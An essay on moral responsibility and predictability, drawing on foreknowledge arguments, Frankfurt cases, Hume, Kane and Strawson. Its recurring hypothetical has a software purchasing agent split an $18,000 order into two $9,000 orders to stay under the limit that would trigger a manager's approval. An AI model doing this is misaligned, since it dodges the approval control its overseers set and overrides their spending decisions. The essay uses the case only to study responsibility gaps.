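# Predictability and Responsibility: Whether a Predicted Agent Can Be Held Accountable

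## What it means to be predicted and to be held accountable

Ethics, the philosophy of action and criminal law all consider whether an agent can still deserve blame or punishment, or owe others an account of itself, when someone could reliably predict what the agent would do. This question overlaps with the problem of free will but is distinct from it. A prediction is made by a particular person on particular evidence, and that person may keep it quiet, pass it on or act on it.

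Suppose an auditor has worked beside a bookkeeper at a small firm for ten years. He knows about her debts, and he knows that she alone checks one of the client accounts. On the first of the month he writes down a prediction that she will take money from that account before the month ends, seals it in an envelope and tells nobody. On the twentieth she transfers $4,000 to herself. Nobody threatened or tricked her. She wanted the money and knew whose it was. Most people would blame her without much hesitation, and it is not obvious that learning of the prediction should change their minds.

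In an artificial version of the case, a company lets a purchasing agent (software that compares suppliers and places orders by itself) spend up to $10,000 at a time without a manager's approval. One evening an engineer runs a copy of the agent on the requests due the next day. The copy receives a request for an $18,000 order and splits it into two $9,000 orders, so neither needs approval. The next morning the agent itself receives the same request and splits the order the same way.

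### Where a prediction comes from

The auditor predicts what the bookkeeper will do from her character. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) gives a happier example, in which a best friend is certain that you will take the job because she knows what you care about and what you will find convincing. Such a prediction anticipates the agent's own reasoning. It also relies on a character that the agent may have helped to form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), Aristotle held that a person's present character comes partly from her earlier choices. If so, the bookkeeper helped create some of the auditor's evidence, though one can object that this only moves the problem back, since those earlier choices came from a character too.

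A stranger could have made the same forecast from statistics about people in her position. Some courts in the United States use such predictions when deciding bail. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on the risk of reoffending or failing to appear in court. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) uses it as a test case. The score reflects how people who resemble the defendant have behaved, and it need not take into account why this defendant would reoffend or miss court.

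A third predictor might work from the mechanism itself, using the state of the bookkeeper's brain or the purchasing agent's code and memory. Nobody can predict next month's theft by examining the bookkeeper's brain, and nobody can run a copy of the bookkeeper. The engineer, however, could run a copy of the purchasing agent and watch what it did. This method works without a theory of why the agent acts as it does, provided that the copy has the same program, the same inputs and the same outcomes of any random draws.

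A prediction's accuracy is separate from its source and can be hard to interpret. If two bookkeepers in a hundred steal, an auditor who predicts that each one will not steal is right 98 times in 100 but has learned nothing about any of them. A single correct prediction also proves little, since he may have guessed. The predictions that trouble people are those that repeatedly come true about choices that seemed open to the person choosing.

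Whether the agent hears the forecast also matters. The auditor uses evidence to judge *whether she will* steal, while the bookkeeper decides *whether to* steal by weighing what she takes to be the reasons for and against it. In Hieronymi's example, you can come to believe that you will lose a match either by predicting the loss or by deciding to throw the match, but you answer a different question in each case. Evidence about what the bookkeeper will do, however strong, is not a decision to do it. So if the auditor had shown her his note, she would still have had to make up her mind, although some philosophers think that a person who really knew what she would do should resign herself to it.

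Last, some predictors can interfere. The auditor could have asked for a second signature on the account, and the engineer could have lowered the spending limit overnight. An old schoolfriend on another continent, equally sure of the theft, could have done neither. In the extreme case, predictors are right because they interfere. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain, announce that you will go for a walk at lunchtime, and then make you decide to go. Their confidence comes from their control over you, so a conclusion about your responsibility for that walk would not apply to the auditor's case without further argument.

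### Being responsible, in more than one sense

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "predicted". Sometimes it means only that somebody caused something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it may still be wrong to blame her. Moral responsibility, by contrast, means being a fitting target of praise or blame.

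Responsibility may itself be several things. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory needs three conceptions of responsibility, and he developed them in a book four years later. Talbert (2016), in a review titled *Responsibility from the Margins* after the book, explains how they differ. An act is *attributable* to an agent when it shows something about her character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. An agent is *answerable* when others can properly ask for her reasons, including why she did this and not the alternative, so she must be able to see the reasons for the alternative. An agent is *accountable* when she is properly subject to blame, sanction or demands for repair. On Shoemaker's theory, accountability concerns her regard for other people, and the typical response is anger or gratitude. The agent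 must have some capacity for empathy, because people who feel this kind of anger are demanding that she take in what she did to someone.

The bookkeeper is responsible in all three senses. Shoemaker's evidence that the senses are distinct is that some people seem to be responsible in some senses but not in others. A psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty but be unable to see other people's interests as reasons, which makes it inappropriate to ask him to answer for ignoring them. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may have poor judgment that it would be unfair to criticize, yet still be able to feel what she has done to a friend.

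Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's article, argues that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability, rather than three. In her view, accountability is answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to someone, and what Shoemaker calls attributability is not a form of responsibility at all. Shoemaker gives the example of a serial killer's mother who goes on caring for her son although she judges him worthless. He thinks her love reflects who she is, but that it would be pointless to demand her reasons for it. Smith answers that the love does rest on a reason, their history together, since a mother who had given the boy up at birth would hardly feel it. She admits that she sees no way of settling such cases by argument. The dispute makes no difference to the bookkeeper's case, but it might matter a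 good deal for the purchasing agent, because one can ask software why it split an order without supposing that it could ever feel the force of someone's anger.

Prediction enters this scheme directly when blame is understood as an attempt to get through to the wrongdoer and everyone can foresee that the attempt will fail. Talbert raises the cases of a devoted Mafioso, whom no reproach will move, and of wrongdoers who are already dead. People are angry with both, and the anger doesn't seem misplaced. Shoemaker can say that the Mafioso's capacity for empathy is only dormant, but he cannot say this of the dead. Talbert concludes that some blame does not depend on being heard. If he is right, an offender's predictable indifference to blame does not exempt them from it.

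### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility. The *control condition* requires that the agent had the right kind of control over the act. What kind that is remains in dispute: some say a power to do otherwise, others a capacity to recognize reasons and act on them. The *epistemic condition* requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what she was doing and risking. (A minority count the second as part of the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record.)

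The epistemic condition is the less familiar of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains it with an example in which John presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. Before blaming John, we would want to know whether he realized what the button did, saw that pressing it was wrong (or at least saw the features that made it wrong), expected somebody to get hurt, and believed he could leave it alone.

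Philosophers disagree about that last requirement, which bears on prediction. Neil Levy holds that we can blame people only if they believed that they had alternatives. Carolina Sartorio replies that a person may be blameworthy even if she knows that she could not do otherwise, as long as this knowledge plays no part in her deliberation. Suppose the auditor had told the bookkeeper that her theft was certain, and she had believed him. Her belief might excuse her on Levy's view, if she took "certain" to mean that she had no alternative, but it would not excuse her on Sartorio's view unless it influenced her reasons for stealing.

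Ignorance does not always excuse, either. If John thought the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the staff booklet unread, most philosophers would hold that his ignorance is his own fault and that he is still to blame. Many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, whether or not he did. An engineer who could have run the copy that evening and didn't bother is in a similar position.

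Legal liability is the duty to bear punishment or pay compensation. Lima and colleagues note that the law can hold people liable whether or not they are morally responsible. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for a harm without having been at fault, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for what an employee did. The bookkeeper's firm may owe its client $4,000 although nobody else there did anything wrong. Ordinary people seem to separate liability from moral responsibility less sharply than the law does. In two experiments with 200 participants each, Lima and colleagues asked about eight notions of responsibility in bail decisions and found that answers about liability clustered with answers about blame, praise and causation. So survey answers about who should pay are weak evidence about who is morally at fault, and vice versa.

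### Determinism is not predictability

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix one future. A choice is predictable if someone could know it in advance, which depends on what the predictor is in a position to know. Pierre-Simon Laplace made determinism and predictability easy to confuse in 1820, when he described determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in the universe and could therefore calculate the whole future. For human beings and other finite predictors, the two are "simply not logically connected at all", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*.

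Determinism and predictability can each occur without the other. The Game of Life is a grid of live or dead cells in which a fixed rule, with no element of chance, determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbors. Yet there is no general shortcut for working out what a pattern will eventually do, and *Ditching Dualism #10* uses the game to argue that strict obedience to physical law leaves the future unknown until it arrives. One can step through a second grid faster than the first, roughly as the engineer did with the copy, but no one has a second universe to step through. In chaotic systems such as the weather, even the smallest error in measuring the starting point grows until the forecast is useless. If the bookkeeper's theft depended on details that fine, the auditor could not predict it even if determinism were true.

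Now suppose instead that her choice is undetermined, meaning that everything about the world up to the moment she logs in is compatible with both her stealing and her closing the file. Suppose also that 95 in 100 people with her debts and opportunity steal when they face such a choice. An auditor who always predicts theft will be right 95% of the time, even though nothing determined these people's choices. Because this case is coherent, we cannot conclude from an auditor's record alone, however good, that the people he predicts are determined.

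Predictors also usually rely on different facts from the ones that worry people about determinism. The auditor knows about debts, an unwatched account and a certain weakness, which are close to being the bookkeeper's own reasons for the transfer. Determinism worries people because much more remote facts, such as the state of the world in, say, 1900, would already entail the transfer when combined with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone ever worked it out.

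An action can be certain to happen and still be under a person's control. Hieronymi describes a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, where the outcome is uncertain but the patient can do nothing to change the odds. By contrast, anyone who knows the bookkeeper well may be certain that she will steal, even though the theft depends entirely on her decision. Hieronymi similarly finds weakness of will no more puzzling for being predictable.

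*Compatibilists* hold that free will and moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. Hobbes and Hume, for instance, thought that the opposite of freedom is constraint, and a bookkeeper who steals because she wants to is not constrained, even if her theft is determined. *Incompatibilists* deny that free will and responsibility are compatible with determinism. They argue that if the past and the laws of nature settle what she does, and neither is up to her, then the theft is not up to her either. Some incompatibilists conclude that nobody is responsible, and others that determinism is false and people sometimes act freely.

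Skeptics about responsibility doubt that anyone ever deserves blame simply for having done wrong. Many of them think that indeterminism would help no more than determinism, because chance gives a person no control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) points out that this doubt is compatible with other kinds of responsibility. A skeptic can still attribute the theft to the bookkeeper's character and ask her why she did it. Derk Pereboom, a leading skeptic, justifies such demands on the grounds that they protect people, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer. On a view like his, holding people responsible requires some predictability, since nobody can aim at improving a person without some idea of how she will respond.

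### What the envelope could change

Suppose the envelope with the auditor's prediction is opened at the bookkeeper's hearing. She might say that she could not have done otherwise, because the auditor had predicted in writing, weeks before, what she would do. That is a claim about control, and to support it she needs an argument that a correct prediction takes control away, or at least shows that she never had it.

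If the auditor had told her what he expected, she could say instead that she stopped trying after hearing it from a man who knew her so well. The prediction would then help explain how she came to act, and the question is whether it belongs in her defense or is one more thing she has to answer for.

Or she might blame the auditor, who knew and still left her alone with the account. This complaint could be entirely fair without reducing her own guilt, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same loss. Blame is harder to assign in the case of the purchasing agent. If it is not appropriate to blame software, and the engineer ran the copy but never read its log, then either he is responsible because of what he foresaw or should have foreseen, or there is a responsibility gap. Philosophers use this term for a harm caused by an artificial agent for which no one can fairly be held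 responsible.

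## Whether a correct prediction removes the power to do otherwise

The bookkeeper claims that she could not have done otherwise because the auditor knew on the first of the month that she would take the money. If someone knows a thing, the argument goes, it must be true. So she had to take the money, and it seems unfair to blame her for what she had to do.

### "He knew, so she had to"

The trouble lies in the word "must". Write p for "the bookkeeper steals on the twentieth", Kp for "the auditor knows that p", and □ for "necessarily". The second sentence of the argument could then mean either of these:

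- □(Kp → p): necessarily, if the auditor knows that she will steal, she will steal.
- Kp → □p: if the auditor knows that she will steal, then she will necessarily steal.

The upper formula is true, but only because nobody counts as knowing something false. If she had left the account alone, we would say that the auditor had been confident but wrong. The argument needs the lower formula, which does not follow from the upper one. Philosophers call inferring the lower from the upper a modal scope error, because "necessarily" applies to the whole conditional in the upper formula but only to its last part in the lower one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* gives the example of a gardener. If Diane planted only six rosebushes, she must have planted fewer than eight, but it doesn't follow that she was unable to plant ten.

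The same article is too quick to treat this as settling the matter, both for God's foreknowledge and for a husband's knowledge that his wife will order the lemon pie. "The bookkeeper steals" would not be a necessary truth even if a hypnotist had made her steal. Showing that the theft was logically avoidable therefore refutes one bad argument that she couldn't have avoided it, but doesn't show that she could have.

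The argument can be repaired by adding □Kp, the claim that the auditor's knowledge was itself necessary. Together with □(Kp → p), this validly implies □p. His knowledge was not logically necessary, since he might have been ill that day and never thought about her. But whatever has already happened seems to be necessary in another sense, because it is too late to do anything about it. Philosophers of religion have built a much better argument on this second kind of necessity.

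### A predictor that cannot be wrong

Plantinga (1986), in *Ockham's Way Out*, quotes an early statement of the problem, in which Evodius asks Augustine how the will can be free if what God foreknew "must necessarily come to pass". In a passage that the Society of Evangelical Arminians reprints, Augustine answers that if you knew in advance that a man would sin, your knowledge would not compel him to, and neither does God's. He compares foreknowledge to memory, which does not force past events to have happened. Boethius, in the sixth century, held that God is outside time and sees all of history at once. God's knowledge would then be more like observing an action than predicting it, and observing an action does not cause it.

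Augustine and Boethius have a good point about causes, but the modern argument does not claim that foreknowledge causes anything. Pike (1965), in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action*, thought Boethius had correctly seen a conflict between certain doctrines about God's knowledge and voluntary action, but had not identified everything that produces it. Suppose Jones mows his lawn on Saturday, and God, who cannot be mistaken, believed long before that he would. Jones could have refrained only if he had the power to make one of God's beliefs false, to bring it about that God had not held that belief, or to bring it about that God had not existed then. The first power is contradictory because God is infallible, and the other two are powers over the past. Pike concluded that Jones had none of them.

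The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) gives a general version, and reports a consensus that this version, or something close to it, is valid. Here it is with the bookkeeper and an imaginary auditor who is infallible:

1. On the first of the month, the infallible auditor believed that she would steal on the twentieth.
2. By the twentieth, nobody can do anything about what he believed on the first.
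3. Necessarily, if he believed that she would steal, she steals.
4. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact entails another, then nobody can do anything about the other.
5. So by the twentieth, nobody can do anything about her stealing, and she cannot do otherwise.
6. Someone who cannot do otherwise does not act freely.
7. So she does not steal freely.

The argument's central inference is from NB and □(B → p) to Np, where N means "nobody can now do anything about the fact that" and B is the auditor's belief that p. This inference contains no scope error, so anyone who wants to keep both infallible foreknowledge and freedom has to reject a premise.

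Boethius rejects step 1 because he holds that God is timeless and so did not believe anything on the first of the month. Linda Zagzebski objects that we seem no more able to affect what God timelessly knows than what God knew yesterday. Peter van Inwagen adds that a timeless God could still cause a stone slab to exist in time, inscribed with what van Inwagen will do at nine o'clock on a certain morning in 2034. The slab would be an infallible version of the auditor's envelope, so the problem remains even if God is outside time.

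William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, held that step 2 does not apply to all of the past. Suppose you have just visited Paris for the last time. That fact is about a past trip, but it is also partly about the future, since it requires that you never go back. Ockham's followers call such facts "soft" and argue that God's past beliefs about our choices are soft too, but they have struggled to define softness. Marilyn Adams, who revived the view in 1967, counted a fact about the past as soft if it entails something about the future. But the fact that Jack was sitting yesterday entails that he will not sit for the first time tomorrow, and by the same reasoning her test makes every fact about the past soft.

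*Freedom and Foreknowledge* (Fischer 1983) raises an objection that a better definition will not remove. For God's belief that Jones will mow to be soft, the same state of God's mind would have to count as a different belief, or as no belief, if Jones didn't mow. This is hard to accept, because a belief held last week seems as much a part of the settled past as an explosion last week.

Plantinga defends Ockham by arguing that Jones has a modest power over the past. Jones can leave the lawn alone, and if he did, God would have believed something different all along. This power would not let him change the past, because there would only ever have been one past, and it need not involve causing anything in the past. Critics reply that Jones has this power only if he can leave the lawn alone, which is what the argument was supposed to settle. The dispute over an infallible predictor remains open.

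### Why ordinary predictors are different

Step 3 is false for the real auditor. His belief on the first of the month is fully in the past, but it did not guarantee the theft. Pike noted this difference between God and human predictors. When an ordinary person correctly predicts what Jones will do, Jones is still able to make that prediction false, although he will not.

Pike's argument requires a predictor who cannot be wrong, and a better record would not make the auditor one. Even a predictor who has been right a thousand times out of a thousand could still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank teller whose alarm sends its signal back in time, so that the police are on their way before the teller presses the button. Apparently, the teller can still decide not to press it only if the system has malfunctioned and the alarm went off by itself. Any real device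 can malfunction, unlike an infallible God.

The engineer who ran a copy of the purchasing agent could still be wrong that the agent will split the order the next morning, because a memory fault or an altered request could change the result. The copy's log entails that the agent will split the order only if we also assume that the program runs deterministically and that nothing relevant differs between the two runs. But under those assumptions, the program, the request and the laws of nature would determine what the agent does even if the engineer had never run the copy. Any threat to the agent's power to do otherwise would then come from determinism rather than from the prediction. The incompatibilist argument from determinism may be a good one, but it applies equally to agents whose actions no one has predicted.

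A forecast can still be *evidence* that someone lacked alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will describes Luke, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he cannot even choose to go outside. His sister would be right to predict that he will stay in, but the phobia, not her prediction, is why he could not do otherwise. So when someone offers a successful prediction as an excuse, the predictor's evidence matters. The auditor's evidence about the bookkeeper included nothing like a phobia.

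### Which facts to hold fixed

If the prediction was correct, there is a sense in which she couldn't have left the money alone. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis 1976) explains why that sense is harmless. In its example, Tim travels back to 1920 and, one day in 1921, lies in wait to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, a clear line of fire and plenty of practice, so he can kill him. But Grandfather died in bed in 1957, so Tim can't. Lewis held that both statements are true, because "can" is always relative to some set of facts. Someone can do a thing if doing it is compatible with the facts we are holding fixed. Unlike an ape, Lewis had the right larynx and nervous system for speaking Finnish, so he could speak it relative to those facts. He couldn't if we also hold fixed that he had never learned it.

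On the twentieth, the bookkeeper has her password, understands what the transfer would do, is under no threat and has a button that closes the file. Relative to those facts, she can leave the money alone. If we also hold fixed that she is about to steal, or that the auditor's note is correct, she cannot. But in that sense nobody, predicted or not, can do anything except what they actually do. Lewis thought that fatalists exploit this ambiguity. They take a fact about the future, which we would normally ignore when deciding what someone can do, and disguise it as a fact about the past. His example was the supposed fact, already true in 1548, that he would not vote Republican in the fall of 1976.

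The auditor's knowledge likewise looks like a fact about the past but is partly a fact about the future. Lewis divides foreknowledge into a belief and the further fact that the belief is correct, and not by accident. The auditor's belief is entirely a fact about the first of the month, and it is compatible with her closing the file. The belief's being correct rules out her closing the file, but it depends partly on what she does on the twentieth. Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* applies the same analysis to a driver who the sheriff knows will break the speed limit tomorrow.

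Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes "compatible" in Lewis's account to mean logically compatible and objects that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, although a person who never learned it can't speak it. Presumably the facts we hold fixed must also include something about how people acquire languages. A more serious limitation is that Lewis does not say which facts matter for blame. Many incompatibilists hold fixed the laws of nature and everything up to the moment of choice, and say that a person could have done otherwise only if another choice was still possible. But even this strict standard gives the sealed envelope no special importance. If her choice was undetermined, everything up to that moment, including the envelope, was compatible with her closing the file, and if it was determined, she could not have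 done otherwise by this standard even without the envelope.

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, about whether a prediction would have been different if the person had chosen otherwise. You may take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Some people take both boxes, because the money is already there or it isn't. Others take only the closed box, because they think that if they took both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the closed box empty. Similarly, one can hold the auditor's note fixed and say that if she had closed the file, he would have been wrong. Or one can suppose that she would have closed it only if she had been a more honest woman, and that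 the auditor would have learned this over ten years and written something else. The two views differ over what else would have been true if she had closed the file, but neither implies that she was unable to close it.

### Whether blame requires alternatives

So far the discussion has assumed that a person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

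He began with threats. Jones decides to do something for reasons of his own. Then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does that very thing. The threat would have been enough to move him, but in fact he acts only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thought that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat. One can object that Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example:

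1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not show his hand.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind and looks for a sign of what Jones will decide. Perhaps Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option, and never before he chose the other.
3. If the sign shows that Jones will decide against the action, Black will step in, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain, and make him decide to do it and then do it.
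4. The sign shows that Jones will decide as Black wishes. Black does nothing, and Jones acts for his own reasons.

Jones could not have avoided the action, yet everything happened as it would have if Black had been absent. Frankfurt concluded that the lack of alternatives is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility because it played no part in leading him to act. He added that a programmed machine, or even blind natural forces, could take Black's place. In his view, we should excuse people only if they acted solely because they could not have done otherwise. This would not excuse the bookkeeper, because he wanted the $4,000.

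Black removes Jones's alternatives by being ready to intervene, not by predicting what Jones will do. He uses the sign only to decide when to intervene. The most influential objection to the example, from David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet, concerns how the sign is connected to the decision that follows. If the sign (or whatever lies behind it) determines the decision, then Jones's choice results from factors beyond his control, and an incompatibilist will deny that he is responsible, which Frankfurt cannot simply assume. If the sign does not determine the decision, then Jones can show the sign that keeps Black from intervening and still decide the other way, so he has an alternative. Either way, the example does not describe someone who is clearly both responsible and without alternatives.

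Some of Frankfurt's defenders, including John Martin Fischer, accept a sign that determines Jones's decision. They argue that if Jones is not responsible in such a case, Black's presence is not the reason, so the lack of alternatives still isn't what excuses him. Others have tried to construct cases without a sign. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (Mele and Robb, 1998) describes a man named Bob who is deliberating about whether to steal a car. Black has already started a process in Bob's brain that will make him decide to steal it at a certain moment, unless he decides to steal it on his own at that same moment. Bob does decide on his own, though nothing determined that he would, and Black never had to predict his decision. Critics doubt that the two processes can meet at a single instant without either interfering with Bob's own decision or leaving him some alternative.

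In David Hunt and Derk Pereboom's reply, the sign is something the bookkeeper must do before she can decide against stealing. Suppose she must first think seriously about the client whose money it is, though this would not guarantee honesty. A device in her brain will force her to steal if she starts to think about him seriously. She never does, and she steals. Nothing determined her decision, but she could not have reached the honest one without setting off the device. This reply seems the strongest, since the sign no longer has to reveal what she will decide. She did have one alternative left, which was to think about the client. Philosophers still dispute whether such a small alternative, often called a "flicker of freedom", can be what makes her blameworthy. An involuntary twitch seems much too slight, but thinking about the client is a better candidate because she should have thought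 about him.

Some compatibilists also reject Frankfurt's argument. Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks his stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense requirement. One reason to agree is that "could have done otherwise" is as ambiguous in Frankfurt's story as it is in Lewis's. Jones had no alternative if we hold Black and his equipment fixed, but if we hold fixed only Jones's own capacities, he was as able to decide differently as anyone else. At most, then, Frankfurt has shown that responsibility does not require an alternative that remains open when we hold fixed *everything* up to the moment of choice.

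### Predicted and left alone

The auditor had no device that could have forced the bookkeeper's choice, as the intervener in Frankfurt's cases does. If Frankfurt's critics are right that blame requires alternatives, the auditor took none away from her, because she could have closed the file and made his prediction wrong. If Frankfurt is right, she did not need alternatives to be blameworthy. The prediction in the envelope therefore does not excuse her on either view.

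Hunt has extended this reasoning to a predictor who cannot be wrong. Suppose Pike's argument does show that nobody can do other than what God foresaw. God's foresight still doesn't explain why the person acts, so she could lack alternatives and yet act entirely on her own. This would be a counterexample to the principle that the argument needs for its last step. It might even be a better counterexample than Frankfurt's, because it involves no sign and no waiting device. Zagzebski points out that the cases differ, since Black would interfere if things went differently and foreknowledge never interferes. Hunt can reply that this difference hardly makes the foreseen agent a worse candidate for blame.

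Determinism remains a separate threat to responsibility. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, showed that one can accept Frankfurt's conclusion and still think that determinism rules out responsibility. Such incompatibilists worry that if remote causes settled the action, the agent was not its source in the way that blame requires. Compatibilists answer that the action need only come from the agent's own reasons in the right way. If so, it matters whether the auditor predicted the theft by understanding the bookkeeper's reasons or because someone had arranged for the bookkeeper to have them.

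## Predictable through reasons, and predictable through manipulation or design

Hume argued in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a chapter he published in 1748, that predictability supports responsibility, because nobody could be responsible for anything unless people's conduct were fairly regular.

### Acts with no character behind them

Hume used "necessity" in human affairs to mean only that similar motives regularly lead to similar actions, so that an observer can infer one from the other. Everyone relies on such inferences. A prisoner with no money for a bribe, for example, sees that his jailer's loyalty blocks his escape as surely as the walls do, and he would rather try to get through the walls. Blame also depends on the link between motives and actions. An action is over in a moment, and we can hold it against someone afterward only if it came from his character, which lasts. A murder unconnected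 to the murderer's character would still be a terrible act, but he would be as innocent after it as on the day he was born. Hume thought that our habits of blame fit this account. We are harder on planned wrongs than on hasty ones, because a hasty temper shows itself only now and then, and we stop holding a crime against someone who has reformed.

Hobart (the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller) argued in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934) that if nothing the bookkeeper wanted or cared about produced her decision to steal, a demon might as well have put the decision in her mind, and we could not blame her for it. He also noticed that much of our praise is prediction, as when we call someone reliable or trustworthy. If you tell a friend you are sure he would never pocket £1,000 left on a table, he won't feel that you have denied his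 freedom, but he may well take offense if you say that he is a free being and you have no idea what he will do. People do resent hearing "I knew you were going to say that", but Hobart thought this was because it makes their minds seem small.

These arguments work against a will unconnected to character, but few incompatibilists believe in one. They can say that character makes a choice likely without settling it, as in the undetermined version of the bookkeeper's case, where her theft would still express what she wanted. Hobart answered that a choice comes from the self only as far as the self determines it, so whatever made the difference between stealing and not stealing was not hers. That is a serious difficulty, but it concerns the last step from a strong tendency to an act. It doesn't show that an observer must be able to predict every choice for which someone is responsible.

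Acts out of character are also a problem for Hume. Suppose a woman who has been honest for forty years steals once, to everyone's surprise. We would still blame her. Hume has to say that the theft revealed a weakness nobody had noticed, which may be true. But if any deliberate act counts as proof of a matching trait, his requirement that blameworthy acts come from a person's character excludes very little.

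### Choices that form a character

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, agrees with Hume and Hobart that a settled character may determine what someone does, and that she may be responsible for it even though she could not have done otherwise. (Libertarians, in this debate, are incompatibilists who think that people act freely.) But he requires that she be at least partly responsible for whatever was sufficient to produce the act. If the bookkeeper's character was enough to make her steal, she must have helped to form it through earlier voluntary choices, and the same condition applies to those choices in turn. Kane concludes that some of them must have had no sufficient cause, because otherwise the chain would go back forever.

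Kane calls these choices *self-forming actions* and thinks they happen when people are torn. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley, and she wants both to get help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that each desire drives its own network of neurons and that each network creates random interference for the other, so her choice is not determined in advance. Whichever she chooses, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts. He compares her to a husband who, during an argument, brings his arm down on his wife's favorite glass table. Even if some chance event in his nerves left it open whether the table would break, that would hardly excuse him for breaking it.

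But the husband was trying to do only one thing, whereas the businesswoman was trying to do two, and critics object that nothing about her explains why one effort succeeded rather than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism calls this the "luck" or "disappearing agent" objection. Libertarians are still working on a reply, including Fiorello (2025), whose doctoral dissertation builds on Kane's theory to try to undercut the objection. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* criticizes Kane on different grounds, arguing that every choice is undetermined on his own naturalistic assumptions. That would leave no separate class of acts that a freely formed character determines.

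If Kane is right, we can infer little about whether the bookkeeper is responsible from the auditor's confidence on the first of the month. Her responsibility for this month's theft could depend on earlier choices, such as whether to pad an expense claim when she was first tempted to at twenty. Someone who knew her then might have had no idea what she would choose.

### Predicting people and managing them

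The auditor predicted what the bookkeeper would do by considering what she wanted and what she believed she could get away with. Dennett's *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973) explains this method with a chess-playing computer. One could in principle predict its next move from the *physical stance*, by applying the laws of nature to the present state of its parts, or from the *design stance*, by working from its program and assuming that nothing breaks down. Most opponents can do neither, so they take the *intentional stance*. They assume that the computer has certain information and wants to win, ask what move would be reasonable, and correct for any weaknesses they have noticed. This works whether or not the computer really has beliefs or free will, and the engineer could use it on the purchasing agent.

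An accurate prediction from the physical stance does not show that the intentional stance was mistaken. A calculator's circuits determine that it will answer 108 when someone multiplies 18 by 6, but 108 is still the right answer. Similarly, Dennett argued, a complete physical explanation of an action would not show that the person had no reasons for it. Such an explanation seems to rule out reasons because we usually look for physical explanations when something has gone wrong, as when a kick turns out to be part of an epileptic seizure.

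Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) draws a contrast that sounds similar. In ordinary dealings we take a *participant attitude* toward people, which leaves us open to gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. Toward someone who is badly deranged we tend to take an *objective attitude*, seeing them as someone to manage, treat or avoid. Strawson wrote that we may fight with such a person but cannot quarrel with him. We can also take this attitude toward ordinary adults for a while, to escape the strain of involvement or to work out a policy, though Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up.

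We can predict someone without taking the objective attitude toward her. Close friends predict each other all the time, and a betrayal hurts partly because the victim was sure it wouldn't happen. We can also predict someone through her reasons without taking the participant attitude. Dennett's example is a hunter who stalks a tiger by working out what the tiger is likely to believe, and a swindler may study a victim's hopes in much the same way. Dennett complained that Strawson had merged the choice of whether to treat something as rational with the choice of whether to treat it as a member of the moral community. Treating something as rational may make the second choice hard to resist, but it does not commit us to it.

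Strawson thought that we take the objective attitude toward deranged people because ordinary relations with them are impossible, not because we first conclude that their behavior is determined or, presumably, predictable. The auditor may be as sure of the theft as a psychiatric nurse is of a patient's next outburst, but he can still feel let down by the bookkeeper and ask her what she was thinking. If he decides that talking to her would be a waste of time and quietly restricts her access, he has begun to manage her, which his forecast did not force him to do.

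### People who can do no other

In 1521 Martin Luther refused to take back his writings and, by tradition, said "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett pointed out that Luther was not trying to avoid responsibility. Cushing (2017), in *Self made The Limits of Pure Internalism for Moral Personhood*, notes that Kane accepts the example. Kane can accept it because Luther's earlier choices may have made him the kind of man who could not recant.

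Bernard Williams called this sort of inability *moral incapacity*. A person considers doing something, perhaps for a long time, and concludes that she can't. What she cares about keeps her from even trying, whereas someone who can't lift a rock finds that out by trying and failing. Anyone who understood her well could have predicted her conclusion, but she still reached it by deliberating, and it would be strange to deny her credit because it was predictable.

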